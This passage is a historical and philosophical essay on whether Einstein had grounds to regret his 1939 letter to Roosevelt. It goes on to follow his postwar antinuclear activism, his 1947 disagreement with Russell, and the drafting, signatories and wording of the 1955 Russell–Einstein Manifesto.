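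Einstein does not clearly admit to having done wrong in any of the well-attested remarks, so there is little basis for saying that he felt guilty about the letter. Agent-regret is more plausible, but it shows mainly in what people do, and Einstein's conduct is ambiguous. After the war he led a campaign against nuclear weapons and, according to Teaching Social Studies, "repeatedly assailed militarism, nuclear weapons, and runaway nationalism". He may have been trying to make amends, but he had been a pacifist long before the discovery of fission and might have campaigned just as hard if he had not signed the letter.

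His position also differed from the lorry driver's in two ways that affect how much blame he could deserve. The driver never meant to go near the child, whereas Einstein deliberately wrote about bombs and described one destroying a port. But Roosevelt, Truman and many others made their own choices between the letter and Hiroshima, while no one else's decision intervened in the driver's case.

### Did the letter bring about the bomb?

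Someone who thinks that Einstein was wrong to sign needs an argument with three premises:

1. The letter helped bring about the bomb.
2. The bomb did great harm.
3. Einstein had, or could have had, good reason not to sign.

Without the third premise, he is at most in the position of the lorry driver, who caused harm and was not to blame.

Historians disagree about how much the letter contributed to the bomb. The Uranium Committee, which Roosevelt set up in response, had little money and moved slowly. Szilard complained that between June 1939 and April 1940 nobody in the United States ran any experiments to test whether a chain reaction was possible. According to Wellerstein, the committee had still not convinced the government's scientific administrators by early 1941 that a bomb was worth trying to build. They thought it possible in theory but unlikely soon. He thinks that if this had not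 changed, the United States would probably not have had a bomb by the summer of 1945.

The decisive push came from Britain. *Oliphant, the Father of Atomic Energy* (Binnie, 2006) traces it to a short memorandum of March 1940 by Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two physicists at Birmingham University who were free to think about uranium because, as foreigners, they could not work on secret radar research. They calculated that a bomb would need only a few kilograms of uranium-235, the rare form of the metal that fissions most easily, whereas most physicists had assumed it would need several tons. Mark Oliphant, the Australian who ran the physics department, sent the memorandum to the government's scientific advisers, who formed a group that became known as the MAUD Committee. In the summer of 1941, the committee reported that a bomb was feasible.

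The British sent the MAUD report to Washington and heard nothing back. Oliphant was about to go to the United States on radar business that August, so a colleague on the MAUD Committee asked him to find out why. He found that Lyman Briggs, the chairman of the Uranium Committee, had left the report unread in his safe. Oliphant tried to interest Briggs, then Vannevar Bush and Bush's colleague James Conant, without success. He then went to California to see Ernest Lawrence, the inventor of the cyclotron (a machine for accelerating particles), and wrote him a summary of the findings. Lawrence took it to the physicist Arthur Compton and to Conant, who this time listened.

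J. Robert Oppenheimer, who later directed the laboratory that designed the bombs, was also at the meeting in California. Years later he called Oliphant's visit an "indiscretion". Holden (2018), in *The Indiscretion of Mark Oliphant*, agrees that Oliphant broke the secrecy rules, but argues that he did it to get the two countries working together faster. In November Bush sent Roosevelt a report by the National Academy of Sciences which, according to the Nuclear Museum, agreed with the essence of the British findings. Roosevelt did not reply until 19 January 1942, and by then Bush had put Lawrence, Compton and others in charge of the work. The programme to produce weapons followed later that year.

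The letter may even have delayed the bomb. Briggs had the British report because he chaired the committee that Roosevelt had set up in response to it. Without that committee, the British might have sent their findings to somebody who would have read them. Nobody can prove this, but it is no more speculative than the usual claim that there would have been no American bomb without the letter.

Other accounts give the letter more credit. The Nuclear Museum has "no doubt" that it was vital, because Roosevelt quickly set up a committee and the work moved from research to development in 1941. *The Manhattan Project: Making the Atomic Bomb* calls Roosevelt's approval of uranium research in October 1939 "merely the first decision among many" that led to the bomb. The American Museum of Natural History takes a middle position. It says the letter helped start the American effort, and two later findings,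 in 1940 and 1941, made the bomb a top priority.

This is partly right. Early in 1940 the Uranium Committee recommended money for Fermi and Szilard's work on chain reactions and for research on separating the rare form of uranium, so Bush had some American research to build on when he took over. But Wellerstein thinks that something like the committee might have started without the letter, and he notes that Roosevelt had already heard about fission from other people. "Vital" is therefore too strong, because although the letter started one phase of the work, something else could probably have started it instead.

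Wellerstein thinks the legend has lasted because it helped the government justify the bomb and was also convenient for Einstein, since it magnified his importance and so his potential influence. People would listen to warnings about the bomb from the man they believed had started it. Wellerstein doesn't accuse Einstein of spreading the legend, though, and Einstein usually played down his part in public.

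### How much of the harm belongs to the letter?

The bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki did great harm, and Einstein condemned them despite their defenders' argument that they saved lives by ending the war. Some Manhattan Project scientists had opposed using the bomb in the war because they feared setting a dangerous precedent. According to the CERN Courier, they also warned in the Franck Report that the United States and Britain would lose moral authority in seeking an international ban if the bomb were used.

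Even if the bomb did more harm than good, only the harm that would not have happened without the letter counts against Einstein. Once physicists everywhere knew about fission, several countries would probably have built bombs within a decade or so, whether he wrote to Roosevelt or not, so it is hard to blame the letter for the hydrogen bomb or the arms race. The deaths in Hiroshima and Nagasaki, however, depended on timing. If the American bomb had been ready a year later, the war would presumably have been over already. The case against the letter therefore depends on whether it brought the bomb forward by the few months that mattered, and historians can't tell.

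### What could Einstein have known?

In August 1939, weeks before the war, Einstein's only evidence was the signs of German interest in uranium that he mentioned in the letter. They did not prove that Germany was building a bomb, and Szilard remembered him as willing to sound the alarm even though it might be false. But the consequences of Hitler alone having such a weapon would have been so terrible that even a small chance of it was a strong reason to warn the President.

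According to the Nuclear Museum, the German programme "never came remotely close" to a bomb. Einstein had no way of finding that out. Even Bush, with the resources of the American government, told Roosevelt as late as June 1943 that he did not really know how far the Germans had got.

McQueen (2017) argues in *When should we regret?* that people should not regret a decision that was justified when they made it. He judges this by the reasons they could have known at the time and by whether the decision fitted the kind of person they then were. A man who wanted to study music but chose physics to please his parents may rightly regret it, because he acted against his own values. The History Reader describes Szilard as pressuring Einstein, who would be in the same position if he had signed the letter against his convictions just to oblige a friend. But Einstein's pacifism already made an exception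 for an enemy like Nazi Germany, and he worked on the text himself, so by McQueen's standard he had nothing to regret.

Two of Einstein's remarks make him harder to defend. He told *Kaizo*'s readers that he had been well aware of the danger to all mankind, and he wrote in the "Pandora's box" letter that the German government had never been the only one he distrusted. If he really thought both things in 1939, he had reason to fear what the United States might do with a bomb, and he cannot plead ignorance of that risk. He could have asked Roosevelt to treat an American bomb purely as a deterrent against a German one, or to stop the work if Germany turned out not to be building one. The letter can fairly be criticised for omitting such conditions, but only mildly, because nobody had produced a chain reaction by August 1939 and a physicist would have sounded odd setting conditions on the use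 of a weapon that might be impossible.

Einstein was right to sign the letter given the evidence available in 1939, though things might have gone better if he had not.

### Changing the facts

Suppose Germany had built a bomb and an American bomb had then deterred Hitler from using it. Einstein's conditional regret would disappear, because he wished he had known that Germany would fail, and in this case it would have succeeded. If the United States had also bombed Japan, he could still feel agent-regret for the people who died there. Any grounds he had for remorse would also remain, since taking a reckless risk is reckless even if no harm follows. Williams observes that a person can be glad of how things turned out and still be alarmed at how they acted.

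If Sachs, who held on to the letter for nearly two months, had never delivered it, and the Americans had built the bomb on the strength of the British findings, Einstein would have made the same choice for the same reasons but caused nothing. He could have regretted Hiroshima only as a spectator. He could still have said truthfully that he would not have signed had he known that Germany would fail to build a bomb, but this would have had little importance. If signing was wrong on the evidence of 1939, it would still have been wrong, just as driving through a red light is wrong even if nobody is crossing. If Wellerstein is right that the letter mattered little, the real history was fairly close to this imaginary one, and any agent-regret Einstein felt was out of proportion to his part in events.

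The third change is to have the United States drop the bomb only on Germany. Roosevelt apparently considered this. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, recalled that Roosevelt asked him in December 1944 whether the bomb could be ready for use against Germany, and that he had to explain it would not be ready until the summer. According to The History Reader, Germany was the only target that Einstein would have condoned. He would then have had no bombing of Japan to condemn, but his conditional regret would remain, because Germany would still have had no bomb. In his remarks about the letter, he regretted acting on a false fear, while the bombings angered him because they fell on Japan. This case separates the two concerns, and nothing he said shows which troubled him more. He might also have felt compunction about the German civilians, even if he thought the attack necessary.

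### Regretting a justified act

McQueen thinks people should resist regret over a justified act, even in the case of Williams's lorry driver. He imagines a careful driver called Sarah who hits a child she could not have seen coming. She may be horrified and regret the accident as anyone would, but McQueen asks what she should reproach herself for. He also thinks such regret can lead to worse choices later. A diner who falls ill after trying an exotic dish and regrets ordering it may turn down the next one, which she would have loved. By the same logic, a scientist who regrets a justified warning may keep quiet the next time.

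Einstein did not keep quiet, and his position was coherent. Williams describes someone who thinks carefully and then sees things go wrong. This person is sorry about the result and so in one sense wishes he had acted otherwise, but in another sense he does not, because he stands by the reasoning that led him to act. *The ‘constitutive thought’ of regret* explains that the philosopher R. Jay Wallace uses "all-in regret" to mean a settled wish that an act had not happened, given everything known to have followed from it. Einstein could have felt all-in regret about the letter in 1954, knowing about Hiroshima and the hydrogen bomb, and still have thought it the right decision given what he knew in 1939. He would have contradicted himself only if he had said that his reasons were good and then blamed himself for acting on them.

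McQueen and Williams disagree partly about the word "regret", since McQueen counts self-reproach as part of it and Williams does not. They also disagree about whether someone who has innocently caused harm has reason to feel anything that a bystander does not. Williams has the better argument on this second point, at least in Einstein's case. He points out that when a justified decision harms people, they may properly refuse to accept the justification. Even if Einstein had good reasons for signing, a survivor of Hiroshima would be entitled to reject them and to expect more from him than a bystander's sympathy.

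## From Einstein's first warnings to the signing of the manifesto

Einstein tried to restrain the use of the bomb before anyone had tested one. In 1944 he proposed that the leading scientists of the Allied countries, including the Soviet Union, jointly press their governments to set up an international army and a supranational government (Mampaey, 2015). He put the idea to the Danish physicist Niels Bohr, in what Teaching Social Studies calls an impassioned appeal to prevent a postwar arms race. Bohr, who was already lobbying Roosevelt and Churchill in private, persuaded him to keep quiet. After Hiroshima, Einstein made his case publicly, and over the next five years his forecasts became much more pessimistic.

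### From two-thirds of humanity to all life

In November 1945 the *Atlantic Monthly* published Einstein's first long statement on the bomb, as told to the broadcaster Raymond Swing. Einstein did not expect an atomic war to end civilization. "Perhaps two thirds of the people of the earth might be killed," he said, but enough thinking people and books would be left to start again.

Einstein gave no calculation for his figure of two-thirds of the world's population, and nobody could have fought such a war in 1945. Two-thirds was then about 1.5 billion people. If each bomb killed 100,000, roughly the average for Hiroshima and Nagasaki, killing that many would have taken about 15,000 bombs, and the world had far fewer than 15,000 cities of that size. He was guessing at a future war between countries with large arsenals. He also thought the threat might do some good by intimidating the human race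 into putting its international affairs in order, which he said people would not do "without the pressure of fear".

In May 1946 Einstein became chairman of the Emergency Committee of Atomic Scientists, whose trustees included Szilard and Pauling. He telegraphed several hundred prominent Americans to ask for $200,000 for a public education campaign. He wrote that the atom had changed everything except the way people think and that the world was drifting toward "unparalleled catastrophe", but this time he did not estimate how many people would survive.

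Within a year the committee was asking for $1,000,000. *Russell, Einstein and the Philosophy of Non-Absolute Pacifism* (Blitz, 2000) quotes Einstein's form letter of 22 April 1947, which told each "Dear Friend" that "there is no secret and there is no defense". Russell received the letter and later declined to contribute, although he admired the committee's work. The committee had stopped active work by about the end of the decade, but the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, which it had helped to support, continued.

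Some of the scientists openly wanted to scare people. Harold Urey, the committee's vice-chairman, began a January 1946 magazine article with "I write this to frighten you." Critics, including David Lilienthal, the first chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, complained that frightened people do not think clearly. Einstein had said himself that he was counting on fear, so the 
criticism fairly described his method, but it did not make his warnings false. Others used similar language. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the American delegate, told the United Nations that its choice was "World Peace or World Destruction".

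Einstein gave his darkest warning on 12 February 1950, twelve days after Truman announced that the United States would work on a hydrogen bomb. He said on Eleanor Roosevelt's new television programme that if the work succeeded, it would become technically possible to poison the atmosphere with radioactivity and so destroy all life on earth. In 1945 he had still expected a third of humanity to survive an atomic war.

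The new weapon explains most of the change, but the two statements also differ in kind. In 1945 Einstein estimated what a war might do, whereas in 1950 he described what would become possible if a bomb not yet built turned out to work, a condition viewers could easily have missed.

The next day J. Edgar Hoover, the director of the FBI, asked his staff for any damaging information they had on Einstein. The timing suggests the broadcast prompted him, but the British had arrested Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked on the Manhattan Project, as a Soviet spy earlier that month, so Hoover had other reasons to take an interest in left-leaning physicists. The FBI investigated Einstein until Einstein's death and never brought a charge.

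### World government and the quarrel of 1947

Einstein's remedy changed much less than his forecasts. In the *Atlantic* he wanted the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union to put their military strength under a world government. He admitted fearing that such a government might become a tyranny, but he feared another war more. He returned to the idea in an open letter to the General Assembly of the United Nations in October 1947, which Ocean Press (2024) includes in a collection of his political writings. There he proposed that voters elect the Assembly's delegates directly. If the Soviet Union refused to take part, the other countries should begin without it and keep membership open to it. Four prominent Soviet scientists replied that world government was a cover for the power of American capitalism.

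Russell had wanted a world government for even longer. Blitz quotes a 1915 lecture in which Russell looked forward to a central authority "able and willing to secure obedience by force". But by 1947, he and Einstein disagreed sharply about how to get the Soviet Union to accept a world government.

They differed mainly over the Baruch Plan, which the United States had presented to the United Nations in 1946. Under the plan, an international agency would control uranium and inspect every country's nuclear installations, and no government could veto the punishment of violators. The United States would eventually give up its bombs. Russell saw the plan as the first step toward world government. When the Soviet Union rejected it, he concluded that Soviet leaders were playing for time until they could win an atomic war. He made this argument that November in an American magazine article, "Still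 Time for Good Sense".

Einstein called the article brilliant and offered to have the Emergency Committee reprint it as a pamphlet if Russell made some changes. He tore the pages out of the magazine, labelled passages A to F in blue ink and posted them to Russell with a letter of comments dated 19 November. The pages later became separated from the letter. Blitz found them in a file in the Russell Archives and recognized the handwriting because the E matched the one in Einstein's signature.

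Three of the comments went to the heart of the disagreement:

- On the Baruch Plan, Einstein agreed that it was sensible but thought it lopsided. The Soviet Union would have to accept its demands at once, while the United States would decide when to hand over its bombs. He also thought that Soviet leaders feared having so many Western inspectors in their country.
- On Soviet intentions, he objected to the suggestion that the Soviet Union had refused because it was planning a war of aggression. He warned that publishing this would increase the danger of a preventive war, an attack meant to defeat the Soviet Union before it had the bomb.
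- On leadership, he wanted to give the United States as small a role as possible, because a certain feeling of superiority had already spread there.

Russell replied on 24 November that peace had only a slender chance, which depended on "frightening Russia". He had favoured appeasing Germany before 1939 and did not want to repeat the mistake. He denied saying that the Soviet Union was preparing to attack anyone. He had meant that it expected to have to fight a defensive war, but he added that "the line of action is the same in either case". He thought the smaller powers would be too frightened to act without American leadership.

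The full text is in *Record Detail for 76414*, an entry in BRACERS, the online catalogue of Russell's correspondence. It includes a sentence Blitz omits, in which Russell accepts two of Einstein's six changes. Russell was more flexible than Blitz's extracts make him look, but he conceded none of the three main points.

Einstein had the better case on the second point. If Russell thought the same policy was right whether the Soviet Union was planning to attack or only to defend itself, he did not need to publish the more alarming interpretation, and Einstein was right about how people might use it. Russell's strongest point was that no agreement would work without inspection. Einstein explained why the Soviet leaders disliked inspectors but did not suggest another way to check what they were doing.

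Later events fit Einstein's view of Soviet intentions better than Russell's. The Soviet Union backed down over its blockade of Berlin in 1949 and did not use the Korean War as an opening to attack Western Europe. But those events do not prove Russell wrong, because American bombs may have deterred the Soviets.

Russell later played down how far he had gone. In *Bertrand Russell's Work for Peace [to 1960]* (Russell and Russell, 2009), which he partly dictated to his wife Edith, he says he thought the United States could force the Soviet Union to accept the plan, if necessary by threatening war, but that he "never urged this publicly". Yet in April 1947 he had asked the House of Lords what degree of coercion would be proper, and in a pamphlet that year he argued that if diplomatic pressure failed, war was inevitable sooner or later and would be less destructive if it came soon. Blitz points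 out that Russell always attached conditions to such statements in public, but a reader who thought diplomacy had failed could only conclude that an early war was better than a late one. Scholars still disagree about whether Russell advocated preventive war.

### Pacifism with exceptions

Both men called themselves pacifists throughout this period, though Einstein, as he told Shinohara, made an exception for an enemy like Nazi Germany. Russell had worked out a similar position in a 1943 essay, "The Future of Pacifism". In it he made two distinctions:

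- An absolute pacifist thinks it wrong to take human life in any circumstances. A relative pacifist thinks that a war is justified only in rare cases, and that people caught up in the excitement of its outbreak nearly always underestimate the harm it will do.
- An individual pacifist refuses to fight. A political pacifist tries to stop governments from going to war, and might accept a war once it has begun.

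Russell defended relative political pacifism. He thought it worth fighting to keep the Nazis from conquering England or America, but far better to prevent the conquest without a war. Blitz calls the position Russell and Einstein shared non-absolute pacifism.

In 1930 Einstein and Russell both signed a statement for disarmament, which warned that a new war would annihilate much of the population with fire, poison gas and chemicals. Einstein gave up his opposition to military service in 1933, when the Nazis took power, and Russell gave up his in 1940. In 1936 Russell still expected bombers to devastate cities within days and destroy the civilization that depended on them, and he thought passive resistance was the only answer. Early in 1941 he admitted in a letter to the *New York Times* that he had overestimated the destruction. Because he had wrongly predicted once before that a war would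 end civilization, his critics in 1955 had some reason for caution, even though the weapons were now far more powerful.

Blitz concludes that the quarrel of 1947 was about circumstances, not principle. That is right but incomplete, because the principle settled very little. Russell could use it to oppose a war with Germany in 1936, to support one in 1940 and to consider threatening the Soviet Union with one in 1947. In each case his position depended mostly on his estimate of the enemy and of the weapons.

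Blitz also argues that Russell's position on the Soviet Union was consistent with his pacifism, partly because Russell defined aggression as any act of war that the international authority had not sanctioned. A war to make the Soviet Union accept international control would then not count as aggression. But no such authority existed in 1947, so the war would have been aggression by Russell's own definition.

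Russell changed his mind about policy as the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, Stalin died in 1953, and the United States tested Bravo at Bikini in 1954. Senator Joseph McCarthy's campaign against suspected Communists also alarmed him. In June 1953 he wrote to the *New York Times* to defend Einstein, who had urged intellectuals not to cooperate with the campaign. Einstein thanked him and said that hardly any other prominent figure had spoken up. By 1960 Russell thought no war justifiable if both sides had nuclear weapons, and said his position differed in practice "very little from that of an absolute pacifist".

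### "Man's Peril"

In April 1954, a few weeks after Bravo, Russell took part in a BBC television programme about the hydrogen bomb with Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist who had worked on the Manhattan Project. Rotblat (1998), in *Bertrand Russell and the Pugwash Movement*, recalls giving viewers the official line that the new bomb produced little more radioactivity than the Hiroshima bomb. Some months later, a Japanese scientist showed him measurements from the *Lucky Dragon* that contradicted this. Rotblat worked out that the bomb must have had an outer layer of uranium, which the fusion stage caused to split, producing enormous amounts of fallout. He kept Russell informed as he worked.

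Russell decided to warn the public over the radio. As he tells it in *The Autobiography of Bertrand Russell*, he first wanted to read from one of his books, but the BBC refused to repeat published material. He wrote a new talk, found it "anaemic", threw it away and started again. The BBC then worried that he would bore and frighten listeners, and asked him to debate a cheerful young footballer instead. Russell refused, and the BBC eventually let him speak alone.

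Russell gave the talk, now known as "Man's Peril", on 23 December 1954. McMaster University, which holds his papers, puts the audience at more than six million. He appealed to his listeners as a human being to other human beings, asking them to "remember your humanity, and forget the rest". If they could not, he said, nothing lay before them but universal death.

Newspapers in several countries reprinted Russell's talk, and various organizations distributed it as a leaflet. He received more letters and invitations than he could deal with. According to Blitz, those who wrote included a Quaker and a person with links to Communist groups, as well as Lord Rothschild. A councillor from Battersea, in London, told Russell that under the borough's plan for a nuclear attack, everyone was to run to Battersea Park when the siren sounded and board buses to safety in the country. At one of the meetings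 that followed, a man shouted that Russell looked like a monkey. Russell replied that in that case he had the pleasure of hearing the voice of his ancestors.

### The idea of a joint statement

In the talk, Russell had suggested that neutral countries appoint a commission to study the effects of nuclear war. He soon replaced this with a plan for a statement by eminent scientists from both sides of the Cold War. In the *Autobiography* he writes that the idea "had occurred to me", but his correspondence suggests that he had help.

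The German physicist Max Born wrote to Bertrand Russell on 21 January 1955. Born told Otto Hahn, the chemist who discovered fission, that he had proposed a public warning by leading scientists, perhaps all of them Nobel laureates, and that Russell had taken up the idea. The historian Horst Kant quotes this account in a paper on Hahn. McMaster University's *The Russell-Einstein Manifesto* includes a "plan of action" that Russell dictated to his wife, Edith, on 25 January. On 31 January Frédéric Joliot-Curie, the French physicist whose group had published on neutrons in 1939, also wrote to Russell to suggest a campaign.

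Rotblat had been making his own plans with Eugene Rabinowitch, editor of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. In *The Early Days of Pugwash* (Physics Today), he recalls that they already had an agenda for a conference of scientists from East and West. Several people were thinking along the same lines, but Russell turned the idea into a text and a list of names.

### Einstein's advice and assent

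On 11 February Russell wrote to Einstein to ask whether it would be possible to get "six men of the very highest scientific repute, headed by yourself", to make a solemn statement about the need to avoid war. Einstein replied on 16 February that he agreed "with every word" (*Einstein, Russell, and the Bomb*, History News Network). He suggested about twelve signatories and wanted a politically balanced list, so that a known Communist such as Joliot-Curie could sign if people from the other camp did too.

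Einstein did slightly more than send Russell names, though Russell later wrote that Einstein was too ill to do anything else. On 2 March Einstein wrote to Bohr, asking him to support Russell. Two days later, according to BRACERS, he told Russell that he had done so, asked him to act as "dictator" of the project, and suggested inviting Albert Schweitzer, the doctor and Nobel peace laureate, for his moral influence. By "dictator" he presumably meant that Russell should make the decisions without consulting everyone.

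Russell based the statement on "Man's Peril" and sent it to Einstein on 5 April with a list of fifteen people he proposed to invite. In a three-sentence reply on 11 April, Einstein thanked Russell for the letter, said he was "gladly willing to sign your excellent statement" without asking for any changes, and agreed with his choice of signatories.

By the time the reply arrived in England, Russell had gone to Rome to speak to a meeting of parliamentarians. He spoke about the Formosa Strait crisis, which had also worried Einstein in his last weeks. *Bertrand Russell On World Peace* (Press, 1955), a newspaper report dated 18 April, quotes him as saying it was not worth "destroying the human race for Formosa and two tiny islands".

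Einstein died that day. Russell was flying from Rome to Paris when the pilot announced the news. He wrote that he "felt shattered," partly because he thought the plan would collapse without Einstein's support. At his hotel in Paris he found the letter, forwarded from London.

### Who signed and who refused

Russell seems to have started looking for other signatories before he had this letter, though Rotblat remembers him starting only afterwards. Russell says that he wrote to the scientists shortly before leaving for Rome, and Born's letters support him. On 14 April, while Einstein's answer was still on its way to Russell, Born told Hahn that he would sign because Russell and Einstein would take a refusal very badly. Einstein's name was helping Russell recruit people before Russell knew for certain that he could use it.

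Of the fifteen people on the list, only Born, Joliot-Curie, Cecil Powell of Britain, Hideki Yukawa of Japan and Leopold Infeld of Poland signed. In his memoir Russell describes several of the refusals:

- Niels Bohr ignored letters and telegrams for weeks, then replied briefly that he wanted nothing to do with the plan or the statement.
- Soviet academicians praised the plan with some warmth but would not sign. Russell thought they were still suspicious of the West.
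- The Chinese scientist on the list never answered. Russell suspected that he had misaddressed the letter.
- Lord Adrian, president of the Royal Society, agreed with what Russell had said on the radio. Russell asked him whether he would not sign because the statement was "too eloquent", and Adrian said yes.
- Otto Hahn refused, as Russell understood it, because he was preparing a similar appeal of his own, the Mainau Declaration.

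Hahn gave a different reason in private. In a notebook entry for 12 July 1955, which Kant quotes, he wrote that he had turned Russell down because of the statement's "one-sided left tendency". This is better evidence of his motive than Russell's guess, since Hahn wrote it for himself within days of the manifesto's release. The two explanations are connected, because Hahn designed the Mainau Declaration partly to keep Communists out and left Joliot-Curie and Powell off the first invitation list. Anti-Communism was powerful in West Germany, and he was afraid of seeming close to the Soviet Union.

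Russell thought the Mainau Declaration was weaker for having only Western signatories. Within a year, more than fifty Nobel laureates had signed it. Bohr signed neither the declaration nor Russell's manifesto, but Adrian, Urey and the Austrian physicist Wolfgang Pauli signed the declaration after turning Russell down. These three were clearly willing to warn the public about nuclear war, so something else about the manifesto must have put them off, perhaps its style, its other signatories or the way Russell approached them.

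The other four signatories were not on the original list. They were Rotblat and three Americans: the physicist Percy Bridgman, the geneticist Hermann Muller and Pauling. Pauling heard about the plan secondhand and offered to sign.

According to Rotblat, Russell cared more about political balance than about Nobel prizes, and had invited scientists without a prize from the Soviet Union, China and India. None of them signed. Infeld was the only signatory from a Communist country, and Joliot-Curie was the only declared Communist from the West. The manifesto was the first statement on nuclear weapons signed by both Communist and non-Communist scientists, but its political balance was limited. Russell meant to address Moscow and Washington equally, but no Soviet citizen signed.

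### Joliot-Curie's bargaining

This made Joliot-Curie's signature more important, and Russell nearly lost it. In Paris in April, Joliot-Curie had objected to the word "fortunate" in Russell's draft, which said that death would be "sudden only for a fortunate minority", while most people would die slowly of disease. "To die is not fortunate," Joliot-Curie told him. Russell agreed to remove the word, reflecting that irony is tricky to use with people from other countries.

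Joliot-Curie then fell ill and stopped answering. When he wrote again on 7 June, he enclosed a "Declaration", and Russell marked the differences in the margin, according to BRACERS. Joliot-Curie sent a declaration again on 4 July, five days before Russell was due to present the manifesto to the press. Around this time he told Russell he feared he could not sign after all.

Russell begged Joliot-Curie to come to London, but he was too ill. Their go-between, the strongly left-wing physicist Eric Burhop, helped arrange for Joliot-Curie's deputy, Pierre Biquard, to come from Paris instead. Russell later told Rotblat that, compared with Biquard, Burhop was "the bluest of Tories". The two men reached Russell's house at half past eleven on the night before the press conference.

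They agreed some time after midnight. Russell explains in his *Autobiography* that he could not change the text Einstein had signed, and that it was too late to consult the other signatories. He offered to print Joliot-Curie's objections as footnotes and read them out the next morning, as he had already arranged to do for one of the Americans. Biquard accepted and signed on Joliot-Curie's behalf.

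Russell's first reason was not quite accurate. Einstein had agreed to the statement on 11 April, a week before Russell reached Paris, so the draft he approved presumably still contained the word "fortunate". The version the Nuclear Museum reproduces omits it, describing death as "sudden only for a minority", so Russell had already changed the text for Joliot-Curie after Einstein agreed to it. Removing one adjective did not alter the argument, but the changes Joliot-Curie wanted in July would have. Russell was right to refuse them, since Einstein could no longer approve them.

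The footnotes recorded three reservations:

- Where the signatories asked whether mankind would renounce war, Joliot-Curie wanted to add "as a means of settling differences between States". This would have left room for revolutions and wars of liberation, which many Communists considered just.
- Where they said that abolishing war would require limits on national sovereignty, he wanted to add that everyone must agree to the limits and benefit from them. The Soviet Union had rejected the Baruch Plan because it saw it as a threat to its sovereignty.
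- Where they welcomed an agreement to give up nuclear weapons as part of a general reduction of armaments, Muller wanted this to mean a balanced reduction of all armaments at the same time. Otherwise the West might have given up its nuclear weapons while the Soviet Union kept its larger army.

Each reservation protected something one side of the Cold War cared about. The manifesto did not mention world government, which both Russell and Einstein considered the only lasting solution. Leaving it out probably made the text easier for both sides to sign.

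Russell's worst mistake involved Born, the most helpful of the signatories. In the rush, he left Born off the list and even said that Born had refused to sign. On 31 July he sent Born a press statement apologizing for the error, which he always regretted. Born forgave him, but the mistake had already spread. In September the German physical societies passed a resolution praising the manifesto by Russell and "nine" other leading scientists, and most German publications left out Born, the only German who had signed.

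### Who wrote it

History News Network credits Russell and Einstein jointly with initiating the manifesto. Russell and Russell, by contrast, say that Einstein had no more to do with it than any other signatory, except that his name had great "news value". Edith wrote that part of the account, and Rotblat later had a copy sent to Norway, apparently to support Russell's nomination for the Nobel Peace Prize, so it should be read with some caution. But the account is right about the wording. Einstein asked Russell to write the statement and approved it without changes, and no surviving letter suggests that he supplied a sentence.

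Einstein and Russell had long shared some of the manifesto's ideas. One of its best-known lines, "We have to learn to think in a new way", resembles Einstein's 1946 complaint that the atom had changed everything except people's thinking. Russell may have remembered that complaint, but he had also written in his own 1947 article that the human race must change its political habits or perish.

The account is too dismissive of the rest of Einstein's part. He encouraged Russell at the start, argued for a balanced list, wrote to Bohr, and approved the names. Most of the others did less. Above all, he lent his reputation, which influenced at least one signatory, as Born's letter to Hahn shows.

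Russell did most of the writing before Einstein was involved. He adapted a talk he had given on the BBC seven weeks before he asked Einstein to join him, changing "I" to "we" and making the ending more careful. On the radio he had said that if people could not forget their quarrels, "nothing lies before you but universal death". In the manifesto he wrote that they would face "the risk of universal death". He kept the talk's appeal to "remember your humanity, and forget the rest", which people often quote as Einstein's last message to the world.

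## The manifesto's claim of universal death

Russell based the manifesto on one physical claim, that a war with hydrogen bombs might kill everybody. He and the other signatories worded the claim carefully and drew a sweeping political conclusion from it. Some later copies have changed the wording.

### From the opening to the resolution

The manifesto is a little over a thousand words long. In the version published by Pugwash, the scientists' organization that grew out of it, the signatories begin by proposing that scientists meet to assess the dangers of weapons of mass destruction and discuss an attached resolution. They introduce themselves as "members of the species Man, whose continued existence is in doubt". They ask readers to put aside their feelings about Communism, and promise to say nothing that would appeal to one side more than the other. They argue that because neither side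 can now win a military victory, people should ask how to prevent a war that would be disastrous for both.

Most people, and many officials, still pictured nuclear war as the loss of cities. The manifesto calls that "one of the minor disasters" of a hydrogen-bomb war, because if everybody in London, New York and Moscow died, the world might recover in a few centuries. The signatories were more afraid of fallout, which the Bikini test had shown could spread much further than people had supposed.

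The Russell–Einstein Manifesto poses its central question directly: "Shall we put an end to the human race: or shall mankind renounce war?" It admits that people will find it hard to give up war, partly because doing so means giving up some national sovereignty and partly because "mankind" is too vague to make anyone feel the danger. It rejects the easier course of banning nuclear weapons and keeping war, but welcomes a ban as a first step because it would reduce tension and the fear of a surprise attack. It ends with a choice between "a new Paradise" and the risk of universal death.

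In the much milder resolution attached to the manifesto, the signatories ask governments to acknowledge publicly that a world war cannot serve their purposes, and to settle their disputes peacefully. Jason Dawsey (2023), in the National WWII Museum's *Standing against "Universal Death"*, notes this slide into "a politics of moderation" and finds little in the text for ordinary readers who wonder what they can do. The resolution also leaves a loophole, since a government could admit that a world war would be useless and still keep an army for smaller wars.

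### Certain about politics, cautious about physics

The Russell–Einstein Manifesto states without qualification that governments will "certainly" use nuclear weapons in a future world war, that it is "illusory" to hope to ban the weapons and keep war, and that readers and the people they love are "in imminent danger of perishing agonizingly". It is more careful about what such a war would do. According to the best authorities, the war "might quite possibly" end the human race. "It is feared" that many bombs would bring universal death, and no one can be sure that the worst will not happen. Eight of the eleven signatories were physicists, so the group was more cautious about the subject it knew best than about how governments would behave.

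Russell had been less careful on the radio seven months earlier. In *Man's Peril* (Russell, 1954), he told listeners that a war with hydrogen bombs was "quite likely" to end the human race, that a bomb could be 25,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, and that the animals would die too. For the manifesto he changed "quite likely" to "might quite possibly", cut 25,000 to 2,500 and left out the animals. He made one passage harsher by restoring the line about perishing agonizingly, which was in his radio script but which he had skipped on the air.

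The copies of the manifesto posted by the Nuclear Museum and a Colombian poetry festival have "might possibly" instead of "might quite possibly". But Russell (1961) reprinted the manifesto with "might quite possibly" in *Has Man a Future?*, and the journal *Impact of Science on Society* did the same in 1976. The two copies without "quite" also lack the footnotes recording Joliot-Curie's and Muller's reservations, so whoever made them, or an earlier copy they were based on, was less careful. "Might quite possibly" is almost certainly the original wording. The text Russell sent to Einstein on 5 April 1955, listed in the Russell Archives' *Record Detail for 118893* (2014), and the recording in Pugwash's *Manifesto Press Conference, 9 July 1955* (1955) could confirm this. The difference is small, but "quite" makes extinction sound like a serious prospect, while "might possibly" makes a very weak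 claim.

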